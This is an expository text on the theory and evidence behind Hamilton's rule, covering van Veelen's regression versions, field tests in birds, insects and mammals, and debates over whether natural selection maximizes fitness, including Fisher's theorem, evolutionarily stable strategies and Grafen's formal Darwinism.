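Van Veelen (2025) shows that exactness is no reason to choose one version of Hamilton's rule over another. The derivation from Price's equation requires the regression residuals to have zero covariance with the individual's own genetic value, g. Least squares guarantees this for any regression that contains a constant and a term for g. A modeller can add or leave out any other terms, and each choice gives a different rule that is always exact.

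Each added term contributes one product to the left-hand side of the rule. For a term gᵏg′ˡ, the product is bₖₗrₖₗ, where bₖₗ is the term's coefficient in the regression and

rₖₗ = Cov(g, gᵏg′ˡ) / Var(g)

The rule is that the sum of these products must exceed c. The r for the term g′ is ordinary relatedness, and the r for gg′ is the r₂ in Queller's 1985 rule. Hamilton's rule is therefore the special case of Queller's rule with no interaction. Leaving out the partner gives a still simpler rule, 0 > c.

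All three rules are exact for the pair population with the interaction:

| Terms in the regression | Rule | At frequency 0.2 | At frequency 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| g | 0 > c | 0 > −0.08 | 0 < 0.13 |
| g and g′ | rb > c | 1.36 > 1.28 | 1.29 < 1.42 |
| g, g′ and gg′ | rb + r₂d > c | 1.08 > 1 | 0.87 < 1 |

Nobody uses the rule in the top row to explain altruism. At a frequency of 0.2 it gives helping a negative cost, as if an animal benefited from its own sacrifice, because the regression attributes the help that carriers receive to their own allele. Biologists prefer Hamilton's rule because it separates the effect of an animal's own behaviour from the effect of its partner's. Van Veelen argues that the same reasoning favours Queller's rule when the two effects interact. Only Queller's rule has the same cost, benefit and interaction at both frequencies, because only r₂ changes.

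He proposes that constant coefficients are a sign that a modeller has chosen the right rule. If the coefficients change with the composition of the population, the regression probably lacks a term. In a theoretical model, the modeller already knows how fitness depends on behaviour and can include every term. With field data, researchers have to use statistical tests to find out which terms are needed.

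The choice of regression is open even without interactions. Van Veelen pointed out in 2018 that if both siblings and cousins affect an animal's fitness, a regression that includes only siblings gives one exact version of Hamilton's rule and a regression that includes both gives another. The two versions can differ in their estimates of the cost and of the benefit from siblings.

### Two artificial datasets

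Van Veelen simulated two datasets to show what happens when a regression has too few or too many terms. The trait affected only its carrier, so social partners played no role. Each dataset began with 2,500 asexual parents at each of 11 genetic values (g), from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. A parent's expected number of offspring was 1 + g in one dataset and 1 + g² in the other. The actual numbers varied by chance. He then fitted a straight line and a quadratic curve to each dataset.

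| Expected offspring | Straight line: coefficient of g | Quadratic: coefficient of g | Quadratic: coefficient of g² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 + g | 0.982 | 0.998 | −0.016 |
| 1 + g² | 0.984 | 0.040 | 0.944 |

The quadratic curve's coefficients are close to the true ones in both datasets. The quadratic term is unnecessary in the first dataset but does little harm, since its coefficient is nearly zero. The straight line has almost the same slope in both datasets, although the true relationships differ. In the second dataset, the line's slope of 0.984 is not an estimate of the coefficient of g, which is zero.

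All four regressions, including the straight line that does not fit the curve, nevertheless give the exact change in the average genetic value. The slope of about 1 in the second dataset depends on how the parents' genetic values are distributed. If they were spread evenly between 0 and 0.5, the expected slope would be 0.5 for the curved relationship but still 1 for the straight one.

Van Veelen's method does not predict the outcome of selection either. Benjamin Allen, a mathematician who co-wrote the 2017 critique, points out in *Embracing the complexity of cooperation* (2025) that it begins with a change that has already happened, as the ordinary regression method does. He thinks the advantage of van Veelen's method is that its coefficients describe the interaction meaningfully. In the pair population, someone who had estimated c, b and d correctly at a frequency of 0.2 could use the same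 values at 0.8, and would need to know only how the pairs form to predict the direction of selection.

### The reviewers' reservations

The journal *eLife* published van Veelen's paper with reports from its three reviewers, who disagreed about how much the paper adds. One thought the approach more rigorous than earlier work but doubted that it would be practical. Field biologists rarely estimate every term even in the ordinary rule. They more often compare species or populations to see whether relatedness matters, and these comparisons cannot show whether effects are additive or interact. Van Veelen agreed that his result may not affect such comparisons much, but called for studies of which version of the rule applies to which behaviour.

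Another reviewer largely accepted the conclusions but objected to calling the new form of Price's equation "generalized", since the original covariance equation already applies in every case. Van Veelen agreed about the covariance form but kept the name because the regression form does become more general. The same reviewer questioned whether real populations have a single "true" model, and suggested treating the slopes only as descriptions of one population unless they are used to predict or to identify causes. Van Veelen answered that statistical inference always assumes some process behind the data. His main result doesn't depend on this dispute, because the different regressions give equally exact rules whether or not one of them is the true model.

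The third reviewer rejected the paper, arguing that Hamilton's rule is already exact and needs no extension, and that Smith and colleagues had already extended it in 2010 with an experiment on cooperating bacteria. Van Veelen replied that he had never denied the rule's exactness, and the second reviewer agreed that the original manuscript had made this clear. Van Veelen also distinguished his derivation from the bacterial experiment, in which Smith and colleagues fitted a curve to measured fitnesses. He argued that most of the curvature came from counting the bacteria's descendants instead of measuring their growth rates. On the growth-rate scale, the relationships were close to straight lines, but the lines for cooperators and cheaters were not parallel, so the effects still interacted.

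## Does Hamilton's rule hold in wild animals?

Field biologists rarely know which alleles affect helping, so they cannot track whether those alleles spread. They usually start with a behaviour that animals already perform, assume that selection has favoured it, and check whether rb is greater than c. In most published tests it is, at least some of the time. The result depends heavily on how a biologist estimates how well the animals would have reproduced without the behaviour.

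### What a field test has to measure

Relatedness is the easiest of the three quantities to measure, using a pedigree or genetic markers. The benefit and the cost are harder to measure because each is the difference between the number of offspring with the behaviour and the number without it, as Bourke (2014) explains in *Hamilton's rule and the causes of social evolution*. Researchers can observe only one of these numbers for a particular animal. If a bird helped this year, they cannot observe how many offspring it would have had without helping.

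The usual solution is to compare helpers with non-helpers, and animals that received help with animals that did not. This requires a population with both helpers and non-helpers, and Sibly and Curnow (2017), in *Genetic polymorphisms between altruism and selfishness close to the Hamilton threshold*, ask why a population would contain both. One answer is that helpers often have no good alternative. Some female insects are small because they were underfed as larvae, some male turkeys cannot dominate their brothers, and some bee-eaters help after close relatives have wrecked their nests. Such animals differed from non-helpers before they gave any help, so a simple comparison wrongly attributes the whole difference to helping.

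This can bias the result in either direction. If helpers would have been poor breeders, comparing them with ordinary breeders makes the cost look too high and the rule harder to satisfy. If the animals that receive help are unusually good breeders, the benefit looks too high and the rule becomes easier to satisfy.

In some social bees and wasps, a few females neither help nor nest in their first year, but become dormant early and breed the next year. A study that ends after one season misses this option, which may be the best alternative to helping.

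### Turkeys that court in pairs

Male wild turkeys often court females in pairs, but only the dominant male of a pair mates. Alan Krakauer of the University of California, Berkeley, published a study of these partnerships in 2005. Males that courted alone fathered fewer than one chick on average over the study, while dominant males with a partner fathered seven, according to Indiana Public Media's *turkeys as wingmen*. Science News' *Why a turkey helps a pal find a mate* gives the gain from having a partner as about six chicks.

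Sibly and Curnow's summary of the study implies a cost of 0.9 chicks, a benefit of 6.1 chicks and a relatedness of 0.42. The benefit weighted by relatedness is 0.42 × 6.1 = 2.6 chicks, nearly three times the cost.

This calculation assumes that, without the partnership, the subordinate and the dominant male would each have fathered as many chicks as an average lone male. The dominant male may well have fathered more, but the rule requires a benefit of only 0.9 / 0.42 = 2.1 chicks, so it would still hold if nearly two-thirds of the apparent benefit came from his own quality. The subordinate might have fathered fewer, which would lower the cost and make the rule easier to satisfy.

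### Long-tailed tits

*Helping in cooperatively breeding long-tailed tits* (Hatchwell, Gullett and Adams, 2014) is one of the most detailed tests of Hamilton's rule. It uses records of a population of about 100 breeding adults near Sheffield, England, which biologists have followed since 1994. All the birds try to breed each spring, but 72% of nests fail, mostly because of predators. Pairs that fail late in the season give up breeding for the year, and some of these birds, mainly males, then help feed chicks at another nest.

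Helpers had an average relatedness of 0.16 to the chicks they fed, based on nineteen genetic markers. Each additional helper raised a male chick's chance of joining the breeding population by about 6 percentage points. Hatchwell and colleagues counted only males because most young females leave the area. With an average of 8.9 chicks per brood, just over half of them male, one helper adds about 0.29 male recruits. Multiplied by relatedness, this gives a benefit of 0.0467. Helpers also reduce the father's work, which improves his chance of surviving to breed again. Including this effect brings the total benefit to 0.0479.

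The cost was much harder to estimate. Helpers give up no chance to breed, since males that help stop breeding at the same point in the season as males that do not. The only likely cost is a lower chance of surviving to the next year, but the raw figures do not show one:

| Birds whose own nests had failed | Share surviving to the next breeding season |
|---|---|
| Helped | 56% |
| Had a close relative to help but did not | 24% |
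| Had no close relative to help | 56% |

Helping appears to lower survival by 23 percentage points once the birds' condition is taken into account, even though helpers survived more often (56%) than birds that had a relative to help but declined (24%). Hatchwell and colleagues think that the birds that declined were in poor condition, partly because they had also started breeding later. They made up 42% of the birds that had a relative to help. If the birds without such a relative were the same mixture, 42% of them were weak and had a 24% chance of survival. The other 58% must then have had a 79% chance, because 56% of the whole group survived. Helpers were presumably also strong birds, but only 56% of them survived.

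Hatchwell and colleagues converted this into offspring by multiplying 0.23 by the 0.26 male recruits a pair produces in an average year, and by a male's relatedness of 0.48 to the chicks in his own nest. They weighted a helper's own young by relatedness as well so that both sides of the rule are in the same units. The resulting cost is 0.0287, and the weighted benefit exceeds it by 67%.

The assumption about weak and strong birds matters more to whether helping is altruistic than to whether it satisfies the rule. If helping did not reduce survival, rb would still exceed c, but the helpers would not be making a sacrifice. For the cost to cancel the benefit, helping would have to lower survival by 38 percentage points, so strong birds that did not help would need a 94% chance of survival.

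The estimate of the benefit is less certain. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.11 to 0.53 male recruits, and at the lower end the total weighted benefit is 0.019, which is less than the cost. Competition between relatives, which can cancel the benefit of helping, is probably weak in long-tailed tits because they do not defend territories and nearly all of them find mates.

### Wasps and bees

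Much of the remaining evidence comes from insects in which a female can either nest alone or join another female, who then lays most of the eggs. Sibly and Curnow express the costs and benefits from these studies on a common scale, on which a female that gives up all her own reproduction pays a cost of 1. The rule is satisfied when the last column of this table is above 1:

| Species | Behaviour | r | b/c | rb/c |
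|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wasp *Ropalidia marginata* | Joining a nest | 0.40 | 28.7 | 11.5 |
| Carpenter bee *Xylocopa pubescens* | Guarding a shared nest | 0.42 | 6.18 | 2.6 |
| Wasp *Polistes metricus* | Joining a nest | 0.63 | 2.11 | 1.3 |
| Wasp *Polistes fuscatus*, groups of two | Joining a nest | 0.57 | 1.81 | 1.03 |
| Sweat bee *Lasioglossum malachurum* | Working for a queen | 1 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
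| Wasp *Polistes annularis*, drought year | Joining a nest | 0.50 | −0.39 | −0.2 |

For some species, r is the helper's relatedness to the young she raises divided by her relatedness to her own young. In the sweat bee, r is 1 because a worker is as closely related to the queen's offspring as she would be to her own.

The result for a species can depend on the year and on group size. In *Polistes annularis*, joining a nest did not raise a female's inclusive fitness at any group size in 1977, when a drought seems to have made shared nests less productive. In 1978 it did so in groups of two or three, but not in larger ones. In *Polistes fuscatus*, joining raised inclusive fitness only in groups of two, although females also formed groups of up to nine. Females of a second carpenter bee, *Xylocopa sulcatipes*, gained by guarding a shared nest in 1986 but not in 1987, when few intruders tried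 to take over nests and a female could do well alone. Bourke suggests that such changes could explain why social and solitary females coexist in the same population.

Hamilton's rule fails most clearly in the sweat bee, where a worker gave up about 3.5 offspring and added only about 1.1 to the queen's total. The biologists who studied it suggested that queens manipulate their workers into helping. This might explain the sweat bee, but Bourke cites evidence against manipulation as a general explanation for insect societies.

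### The overall record

Bourke found 12 studies, including all the insect studies above and the turkey study, that had estimated r, b and c in natural populations or provided the data to do so. In ten of them the behaviour was altruistic:

| Result | Altruistic behaviours |
|---|---|
| Rule satisfied | 5 |
| Satisfied in some years or group sizes only | 3 |
| Benefit and cost equal | 1 |
| Rule not satisfied | 1 |

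The other two behaviours benefited relatives at no measurable cost. Female lace bugs lay eggs among those of another female, and cannibalistic tiger salamander larvae avoid eating their kin.

Bourke concludes that the evidence strongly supports the rule. Since the regression version of the rule cannot fail, the studies support the narrower claim that helping usually increases inclusive fitness when biologists estimate its costs and benefits in these ways. The sample is also small, and nine of its 12 species are insects. Biologists tend to study species in which helping is conspicuous, where selection has probably favoured it. Journals have published some mixed and negative results, but nobody knows how many others remain unpublished.

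A stronger test would follow a population over time to see whether helping becomes more common when rb exceeds c and less common when it does not. Bourke wrote in 2014 that nobody had yet shown this in bees and wasps that can live either socially or alone, though he thought it could be done.

In the rifleman, a small New Zealand bird, helpers bring extra food to chicks that are often their younger siblings, and more of these chicks survive to breeding age. Preston, Briskie and Hatchwell (2016) conclude in *Adult helpers increase the recruitment of closely related offspring* that kin selection was important in the evolution of this help. A full test of Hamilton's rule must also measure what the helpers themselves lose or gain, since whether the help is altruistic depends on that too.

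Helpers may have more than one reason to help. *Best of both worlds*, a study of fairy-wrens, reports that helpers fed chicks more than twice as often when one parent was a relative and the other a potential mate as when both parents were relatives. If feeding the chicks improves a helper's chance of mating later, a study that ignores this benefit will overestimate the cost of helping.

### Adoption by squirrels and kangaroos

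A good test also includes cases where the rule predicts that animals will not help. Gorrell, McAdam and colleagues (2010) report such cases in *Adopting kin enhances inclusive fitness in asocial red squirrels*. Red squirrels live alone, but a female occasionally takes in an orphan. The biologists recorded five adoptions in 2,230 litters over 19 years. The orphan was always a relative, and they estimated that rb exceeded c every time. Orphans with no relatives nearby were never adopted. This pattern fits the rule, although five adoptions are too few to show how precisely squirrels follow it.

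Adoption has a different explanation in eastern grey kangaroos. *Adoption in Eastern Grey Kangaroos* reports a rate of 3% over six years, more than ten times the rate in the squirrels. The adoptive mothers were not close relatives of the young, and adoption did not improve the survival of offspring. If r is close to zero, so is rb, and even a small cost to the mother violates the rule. The biologists concluded that the mothers probably adopted by mistake. A behaviour can therefore be fairly common even if selection has not favoured it.

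### Choosing r, b and c in an experiment

An experimenter who sets the costs and benefits does not have to estimate what would have happened otherwise. Waibel, Floreano and Keller (2011) did this with simulated robots in *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism*. Groups of eight robots searched a small arena for food items and pushed them to a white wall. For each item it delivered, a robot could keep a reward of c or let the other seven share a reward of b. A neural network with 33 connections controlled both the robot's movements and this choice, and each connection had its own gene that set its strength.

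Robots that collected more reward were more likely to pass on their genes. This total reward is neighbour-modulated fitness, because it includes the food that other robots shared with the robot, although Waibel and colleagues called it inclusive fitness.

They controlled relatedness by putting different proportions of clones in each group, and combined five levels of relatedness with five ratios of cost to benefit. For each of the 25 combinations, 20 populations of 1,600 robots evolved for 500 generations. Sharing became common whenever r was greater than c/b and rare whenever it was smaller. When the two were equal, robots shared about half the food on average, but the level varied much more between populations, as we would expect if only chance were changing it.

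The rule's predictions were correct even though selection was often strong. More than 40% of the mutations tested changed a robot's foraging performance by over 25%, and the effect of a mutation often depended on the robot's other genes. But the benefits of sharing were additive, because the value of a shared item did not depend on what the other robots did. The experiment therefore shows that the rule can hold when the genetics are complicated, but it does not test whether the rule holds when the effects of different individuals' behaviour interact.

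Bourke says that several studies of microbes and insects have successfully tested the theory by varying r, b or c. Waibel and colleagues argue, however, that nobody can reliably measure the costs and benefits of altruism, even in bacteria. One of the main reasons in natural systems, they say, is that the effects of cooperation interact, as they did in Smith and colleagues' experiment on cooperating bacteria.

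### From one behaviour to a whole animal

A field test usually compares two options, such as helping and not helping. Wild and West describe inclusive fitness as covering all the consequences of all an individual's traits. A helper can therefore satisfy Hamilton's rule without maximizing its inclusive fitness, perhaps because it chose the wrong nest or brought too little food.

In long-tailed tits, helping raises inclusive fitness on average, but a substantial proportion of helpers feed chicks that are not related to them. By Hatchwell and colleagues' figures, a helper needs a relatedness of about 0.1 to the brood to make up for the fitness it loses by helping. A helper that feeds unrelated chicks loses that fitness and gains none, so its inclusive fitness would have been higher if it had not helped.

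Hatchwell and colleagues explain this by the rules the birds use to decide whom to help. The birds recognize relatives by calls they learn while growing up, and they make mistakes. When helping a relative brings a large benefit at a low cost, selection can favour a rule that sometimes leads a bird to help a stranger, because a stricter rule might also make it refuse some relatives. Such a rule could be the best one available even though it leads some birds to a poor choice. To test this, a biologist would have to compare the rule with others the birds could have evolved, which the test of rb > c does not do.

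## What could it mean that selection maximizes fitness?

Biologists who say that selection maximizes fitness may mean that it raises the average fitness of a population, or that it leaves each individual with the best of its feasible options. They may also mean that evolution stops only at such a point, or just that it moves in that direction. Birch (2015), in *Natural selection and the maximization of fitness*, combines these two distinctions to get four separate claims:

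| Claim | Birch's label | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Peak claim | MAX-A | A population is at a stable equilibrium if and only if its average fitness is at a maximum |
| Climbing claim | MAX-B | Away from equilibrium, selection reliably raises average fitness |
| Best-option claim | MAX-C | A population is at a stable equilibrium if and only if every individual has the feasible trait that gives it the highest fitness |
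| Approach claim | MAX-D | Away from equilibrium, selection reliably moves the population towards a state in which every individual has that trait |

A population is at equilibrium when its gene frequencies have stopped changing, and the equilibrium is stable if the population returns to it after a small disturbance. When relatives affect one another, the best-option and approach claims are about inclusive fitness instead of individual fitness.

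The peak and climbing claims go back to a picture Sewall Wright proposed in 1932. In the textbook version, each point in a landscape stands for a set of gene frequencies, and its height is the population's average fitness. Selection moves a population uphill until it reaches a peak, which may not be the highest one. Behavioural ecologists usually rely on the best-option claim instead. They work out which of an animal's options would give it the highest fitness and expect the animal to choose it.

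### When selfishness spreads

Suppose the organisms in the earlier population of pairs met at random, so that relatedness was zero instead of one half. Each would still have 1 offspring without help, and a helper would still give up 1 (c = 1) to add 3 to its partner's total (b = 3).

Since rb is now zero, selfishness spreads. If a share p of the population helps, the average number of offspring is 1 + 2p, so the average falls from 3 when everyone helps to 1 when nobody does. The population then stays at the lowest possible average, which contradicts both the peak claim and the climbing claim. The best-option claim still holds, because an individual with a selfish partner has 1 offspring if it is selfish too and none if it helps. The approach claim also holds, because helpers become rarer in every generation.

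Lehmann and Rousset (2014), in *Fitness, inclusive fitness, and optimization*, show that in any model like Hamilton's, the average number of offspring changes in proportion to b − c multiplied by the change in the helping allele's frequency. The direction of that change depends on the sign of rb − c. If b is greater than c but rb is less than c, helpers become rarer and the average falls. In this example, that happens whenever relatedness is below one-third.

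Selection here is frequency-dependent, meaning an individual's fitness depends on how common each type is. Birch concludes from more than 50 years of research that average fitness does not reliably rise under such selection and is rarely at a maximum when evolution stops. In *Formal Darwinism*, Sarkar finds it implausible that such selection maximizes anything closely related to fitness.

### When the best genotype cannot breed true

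The peak and climbing claims can also be true when the other two are false. The best-known case is the sickle-cell allele in regions with malaria. One copy of the allele protects against malaria, but two copies cause sickle-cell anaemia. Suppose fitness is 0.9 for people with no copies, 1 for people with one copy, and 0.2 for people with two.

Selection stops changing the sickle-cell allele's frequency, q, when both alleles do equally well. Under random mating, carriers of a normal allele have an average fitness of 0.9(1 − q) + q, and carriers of a sickle-cell allele have (1 − q) + 0.2q, counting people with two copies twice in each case. The two averages are equal when q is 1/9, or about 0.11. The population then looks like this:

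| Copies of the sickle-cell allele | Fitness | Share of population |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9 | 79% |
| One | 1 | 20% |
| Two | 0.2 | 1% |

Average fitness is about 0.911, the highest possible at any allele frequency under random mating, so the peak claim is true. The best-option claim fails because about four-fifths of people have a genotype less fit than the best one. Selection cannot give everyone the best genotype, because random mating keeps producing the other two.

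The approach claim also fails. If both alleles start out equally common, half the population has the best genotype, but average fitness is only 0.775 because a quarter has two copies of the sickle-cell allele. As selection makes that allele rarer, average fitness rises to 0.911 while the share of people with the best genotype falls from 50% to 20%.

### Moran's two genes

Average fitness rises in the sickle-cell example because the model has only one gene, random mating, and genotypes with fixed chances of survival. Most traits depend on several genes. *The Effect of Epistasis in the Standard Two-Locus Model* (Deakin 1973) lists three negative results that the statistician P. A. P. Moran proved in 1964 for a standard model with two genes: average fitness does not depend on allele frequencies alone, a population can stop changing where average fitness is not at a peak, and average fitness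 can fall from one generation to the next. Moran concluded that Wright's landscape was a mistaken idea.

A model simpler than Moran's shows how mating can lower average fitness. Suppose organisms carry one copy each of two genes, the first with alleles X and x and the second with alleles Y and y. The matched types, XY and xy, have a fitness of 1, and the mismatched types, Xy and xY, have a fitness of 0.5. If half of the population is XY and half is xy, average fitness is 1. Half of all matings are between XY and xy, and half of the offspring from these matings are mismatched. A quarter of the next generation is therefore mismatched, and average fitness falls to 0.875.

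Selection now works against the mismatched types and raises the matched share from 75% to 86%. But mating lowers it to 68% in the next generation, and average fitness falls again, to 0.84. All four alleles are still as common as they were at the start. Selection favours alleles that do well in their present carriers, but the offspring inherit new combinations of alleles.

Hastings (1987), in *Monotonic Change of the Mean Phenotype in Two-Locus Models*, studied two-gene models in which an intermediate value of a trait is best. The population's average trait value moves steadily closer to the best value, but average fitness does not rise steadily. This is similar to the approach claim, but concerns the average trait value rather than each individual's.

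### Fisher's fundamental theorem

Defenders of the climbing claim have often cited Fisher's fundamental theorem of 1930. In the old reading, average fitness rises at a rate equal to the genetic variance in fitness, so it can never fall, because a variance cannot be negative. Wright took the theorem to support his landscape, and East Tennessee State University's *Adaptive Topographies* (2003) still teaches it as a force that pulls populations uphill. But average fitness does fall in Moran's model, and Fisher, who strongly opposed Wright's reading, had constructed his own example in which it falls.

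George Price proposed the modern reading in 1972. On his account, the theorem describes only part of the change in average fitness. It gives the change that would occur if allele frequencies changed as they actually do but each allele's average effect on fitness stayed the same. For generations that do not overlap, the result is

partial change in average fitness = V / w̄

where w̄ is average fitness and V is the additive genetic variance, the part of the variance in fitness that the alleles' average effects account for.

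In the random pairs, when half of the population helps, helpers average 1.5 offspring and non-helpers 2.5. V is then 0.25, average fitness is 2, and the partial change is 0.25 / 2 = 0.125. Selection reduces the share of helpers from 50% to 37.5%. If helpers still averaged 1.5 offspring and non-helpers 2.5, the population's average would rise to 0.375 × 1.5 + 0.625 × 2.5 = 2.125, an increase of 0.125, as the theorem requires. But everyone now receives less help, so both types average 0.375 fewer offspring, and the population's average falls from 2 to 1.75.

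Lehmann and Rousset show that Hamilton's proof about average inclusive fitness is a partial result of the same kind. Average inclusive fitness also rises by 0.125 in this example, because it leaves out the help that individuals no longer receive. In a population of constant size, the average number of surviving offspring is always 1, so the total change is zero, even though the partial change is positive whenever differences in fitness are inherited. As fitter individuals become more common, everyone faces stronger competitors, which exactly cancels the gain.

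Some theorists, including Frank and Grafen, treat the partial change as the part due to natural selection. Birch and the geneticist Warren Ewens disagree, because selection also changes the alleles' average effects. In the random pairs, for example, individuals receive less help because selection has removed helpers. Samir Okasha suggests that the theorem describes selection in a constant environment, if we count all the other genes as part of each allele's environment. Birch replies that selection always changes this environment when genes interact or fitness is frequency-dependent. So the modern theorem, though true, gives no reason to expect mean fitness to increase.

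### Strategies that are best replies to themselves

The best-option claim does not require average fitness to rise, but it needs a stricter idea of stability. Maynard Smith and Price supplied one in 1973 with the evolutionarily stable strategy. When everyone follows such a strategy, no rare alternative can spread, so the population is uninvadable. A strategy can be any inherited trait or rule of behaviour.

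Let E(S, T) be the expected number of offspring of an individual with strategy S whose partner has strategy T. If partners meet at random, S is evolutionarily stable if, for every feasible alternative T, either

E(S, S) > E(T, S)

or

E(S, S) = E(T, S) and E(S, T) > E(T, T).

While T is rare, nearly everyone's partner follows S. If T did better than S with such partners, it would spread, so an uninvadable strategy must be a best reply to itself. Game theorists call a situation a Nash equilibrium when all players make best replies to one another. In the random pairs, not helping is evolutionarily stable, because an individual with a selfish partner has 1 offspring by not helping and none by helping.

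If S and T do equally well with partners that follow S, selection favors whichever does better in the rare meetings with T. This happens in the Hawk–Dove game, where two animals compete for food worth 2 offspring. Doves share the food with each other and leave it to a hawk. Two hawks fight until one wins the food and the other is injured and has 4 fewer offspring, so they average −1 each. The evolutionarily stable strategy is to play hawk half the time. Hawks and doves both average 0.5 against this mixed strategy, as does the mixed strategy itself. But the mixed strategy does better against a hawk than another hawk does (−0.5 compared with −1), and better against a dove than another dove does (1.5 compared with 1). Everyone would average 1 if all the animals were doves, so selection again does not maximize the average.

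### The streetcar argument

The sickle-cell equilibrium is stable as long as the population has only the two existing alleles. Suppose a new allele protected against malaria without ever causing anaemia, so that all its carriers had a fitness of 1. The population's average fitness is 0.911, so the new allele would spread.

In *Darwinian adaptation, population genetics and the streetcar theory of evolution*, Hammerstein (1996) built a general argument on this possibility. He compared an evolving population to a streetcar that makes several temporary stops before its final one. The temporary stops, such as the sickle-cell equilibrium, depend on genetic details, and the population leaves them when a mutation removes the genetic obstacle. It can stay permanently only where none of the mutations expected in the long run can spread, and Hammerstein argued that individuals there make best replies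 to one another. This supports the best-option claim for long-term equilibria but not the peak claim, because average fitness can be low even when everyone makes a best reply.

The argument requires time, a supply of suitable mutations and a stable environment. Even with the large advantage in the sickle-cell example, an allele that started as one copy in 20,000 would need more than 80 generations, or about 2,000 years in humans, to reach a frequency of 10%. Chance could easily eliminate it while it was rare, and the right mutation might never occur. Birch's *Fitness maximization* points out that, on this account, selection alone often cannot produce the best option, because mutation has to remove the obstacles.

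Ilan Eshel and Marcus Feldman proved related results, which they expected to hold only if selection on the trait stayed the same during the slow moves between genetic equilibria. They expected populations in a newly colonized habitat to be near a short-term equilibrium instead. A change in conditions can change which alleles selection favors. For example, the sickle-cell allele is becoming rarer in the United States, partly because malaria is absent there, according to Why Evolution Is True's *Brian Charlesworth on why a new finding supposedly showing that neo-Darwinism is wrong is itself wrong* (2022). A new allele that protected against malaria would have no advantage there either.

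The argument is also difficult to test, because a biologist who finds animals behaving suboptimally can always suppose that the population has not reached its final stop. In practice, behavioural ecologists bet that genetic details have not kept a behaviour far from the best option, which Grafen named the "phenotypic gambit" in 1984. Birch considers the gambit a good way to find hypotheses, but not a reason to believe them before anyone has checked the genetics.

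### Populations that are still changing

A population may never evolve a strategy that would be uninvadable once everyone followed it. Huttegger and Zollman argue in *Methodology in Biological Game Theory* that biologists who look only for such strategies can therefore form a misleading view of evolution.

Some games have no single strategy that resists all the others. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, each of the three strategies beats one of the others and loses to the remaining one. If strategies in a population are related this way, another strategy can always displace the most common one, so the population may cycle through all three. In 1996 Barry Sinervo and Curtis Lively described such a cycle among male side-blotched lizards, which have three ways of competing for mates. Improvements never accumulate in such a cycle, even though the fitter type spreads at every step.

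A population can also evolve steadily towards a state that rare variants can invade. At an evolutionary branching point, individuals with the common trait value have lower fitness than rare variants with higher or lower values. Selection brings the population to this point and then splits it into two diverging types.

Even where the best-option claim is true, it describes only populations at long-term equilibrium. It doesn't tell us how far the members of a changing population are from their best option, or whether selection is bringing them closer. If true, the approach claim would mean that selection does bring them closer, but neither evolutionary stability nor the streetcar argument supports it. Grafen's formal Darwinism project, which links changes in gene frequency to optimal behaviour, also covers populations that are still evolving.

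## What did Grafen's formal Darwinism project prove?

Population geneticists model natural selection with equations that describe how gene frequencies change, while behavioural ecologists use models in which an animal picks the best of its options. Alan Grafen's formal Darwinism project aims to prove connections between the two approaches. *A First Formal Link between the Price Equation and an Optimization Program* (Grafen 2002) proved the first connections, for organisms that do not affect one another's fitness. In 2006 Grafen proved similar results for social behaviour, with inclusive fitness as the quantity maximized.

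The 2006 proof shows that, under certain conditions, gene frequencies change in line with inclusive fitness. It also shows that if no possible gene is under selection and no feasible mutant could spread, every individual is maximizing its inclusive fitness. It doesn't show that a population will reach that state or remain in it.

### Optimization programmes

An optimization programme is a precise statement of a decision problem. It has an agent that makes the decision, a set of feasible strategies, and a maximand that gives each strategy a score:

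maximize F(φ), where φ is in Φ

Here φ is a strategy, Φ is the set of feasible strategies, and F is the maximand. A solution is any feasible strategy that maximizes F, and there may be several.

Suppose an asexual plant can flower in April, May or June, and would leave 2, 3 or 1 surviving offspring respectively. The feasible set contains the three months, the maximand is the number of offspring, and the solution is to flower in May.

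Grafen (2008) points out in *The simplest formal argument for fitness optimization* that a biologist can write down such a problem without claiming that any population has solved it. The programme also specifies what the agent controls. In this one, an individual plant controls its own flowering time. In a programme for average fitness, the agent would have to control the gene frequencies of the whole population. Grafen therefore considers it irrelevant to his project that average fitness sometimes falls.

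### Scope and potential for selection

Two further definitions connect the programme to genetics. There is *scope for selection* if the population average of at least one possible genetic value is expected to change in the next generation. Grafen allows any assignment of genetic values to individuals, including values for imaginary genes. So there is scope for selection whenever individuals differ in expected fitness, because one can always imagine a gene that only the fitter ones carry.

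There is *potential for positive selection* when some feasible strategy would spread if a mutant had it. To test for this, Grafen imagines that one individual in a population of n switches strategy. If everyone else has the same fitness and the mutant has δ more offspring, the covariance between fitness and the mutant's allele is δ(n − 1)/n², which is positive exactly when δ is.

For example, nine of ten plants flower in April and have 2 offspring each, while a mutation makes the tenth flower in May and have 3. The covariance is 0.09, and dividing it by the average fitness of 2.1 gives 0.043. The mutant allele's frequency therefore rises from 10% to 14.3%, or 3 of the 21 offspring.

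### The four links

In the non-social proof, the maximand F is an individual's expected fitness relative to the population average. Let F* be the highest value that any feasible strategy can give, and Δḡ the expected change in average genetic value. Grafen proved four links:

| Link | If | Then |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Every individual has an optimal strategy (F = F* for all) | No scope for selection (Δḡ = 0 for every possible g) and no potential for positive selection |
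| 2 | All individuals do equally well, but not optimally (F is the same for all and below F*) | No scope for selection, but potential for positive selection |
| 3 | Individuals differ in F | Scope for selection, and Δḡ = Cov(F, g) for every g |
| 4 | There is no scope for selection and no potential for positive selection | Every individual has an optimal strategy (F = F* for all) |

If all the plants flower in May, link 1 applies. If they all flower in April, no gene frequency is expected to change, but a mutant that flowered in May would spread, as link 2 implies. If half flower in April and half in May, link 3 applies. The allele for flowering in May has a covariance of 0.1 with relative fitness, so its frequency rises from 50% to 60%.

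Link 4 is the only one that infers optimal behaviour from genetics. If there is no scope for selection, all individuals must have the same expected fitness, because otherwise an imaginary gene carried by the fitter ones would spread. If there is also no potential for positive selection, no feasible strategy does better than the ones individuals already use.

Grafen admits that these results are not very surprising in the simplest case, and that the proofs have little substance. He values them because each step shows which assumption has to change when the model becomes more realistic.

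### An agent with correct beliefs

Biologists had disagreed about the kind of average that selection maximizes when fitness depends on chance. In Grafen's proofs, it is the ordinary arithmetic average of relative fitness.

Suppose good and bad years are equally likely, and nearly all plants have 4 offspring in a good year and 1 in a bad year. A mutant that has 3 in a good year and 1.5 in a bad year has fewer on average, 2.25 compared with 2.5. But its fitness relative to the rest of the population is 0.75 in a good year and 1.5 in a bad year, an average of 1.125, so it is expected to become more common. This is because an extra offspring makes up a larger share of the next generation when other plants have few.

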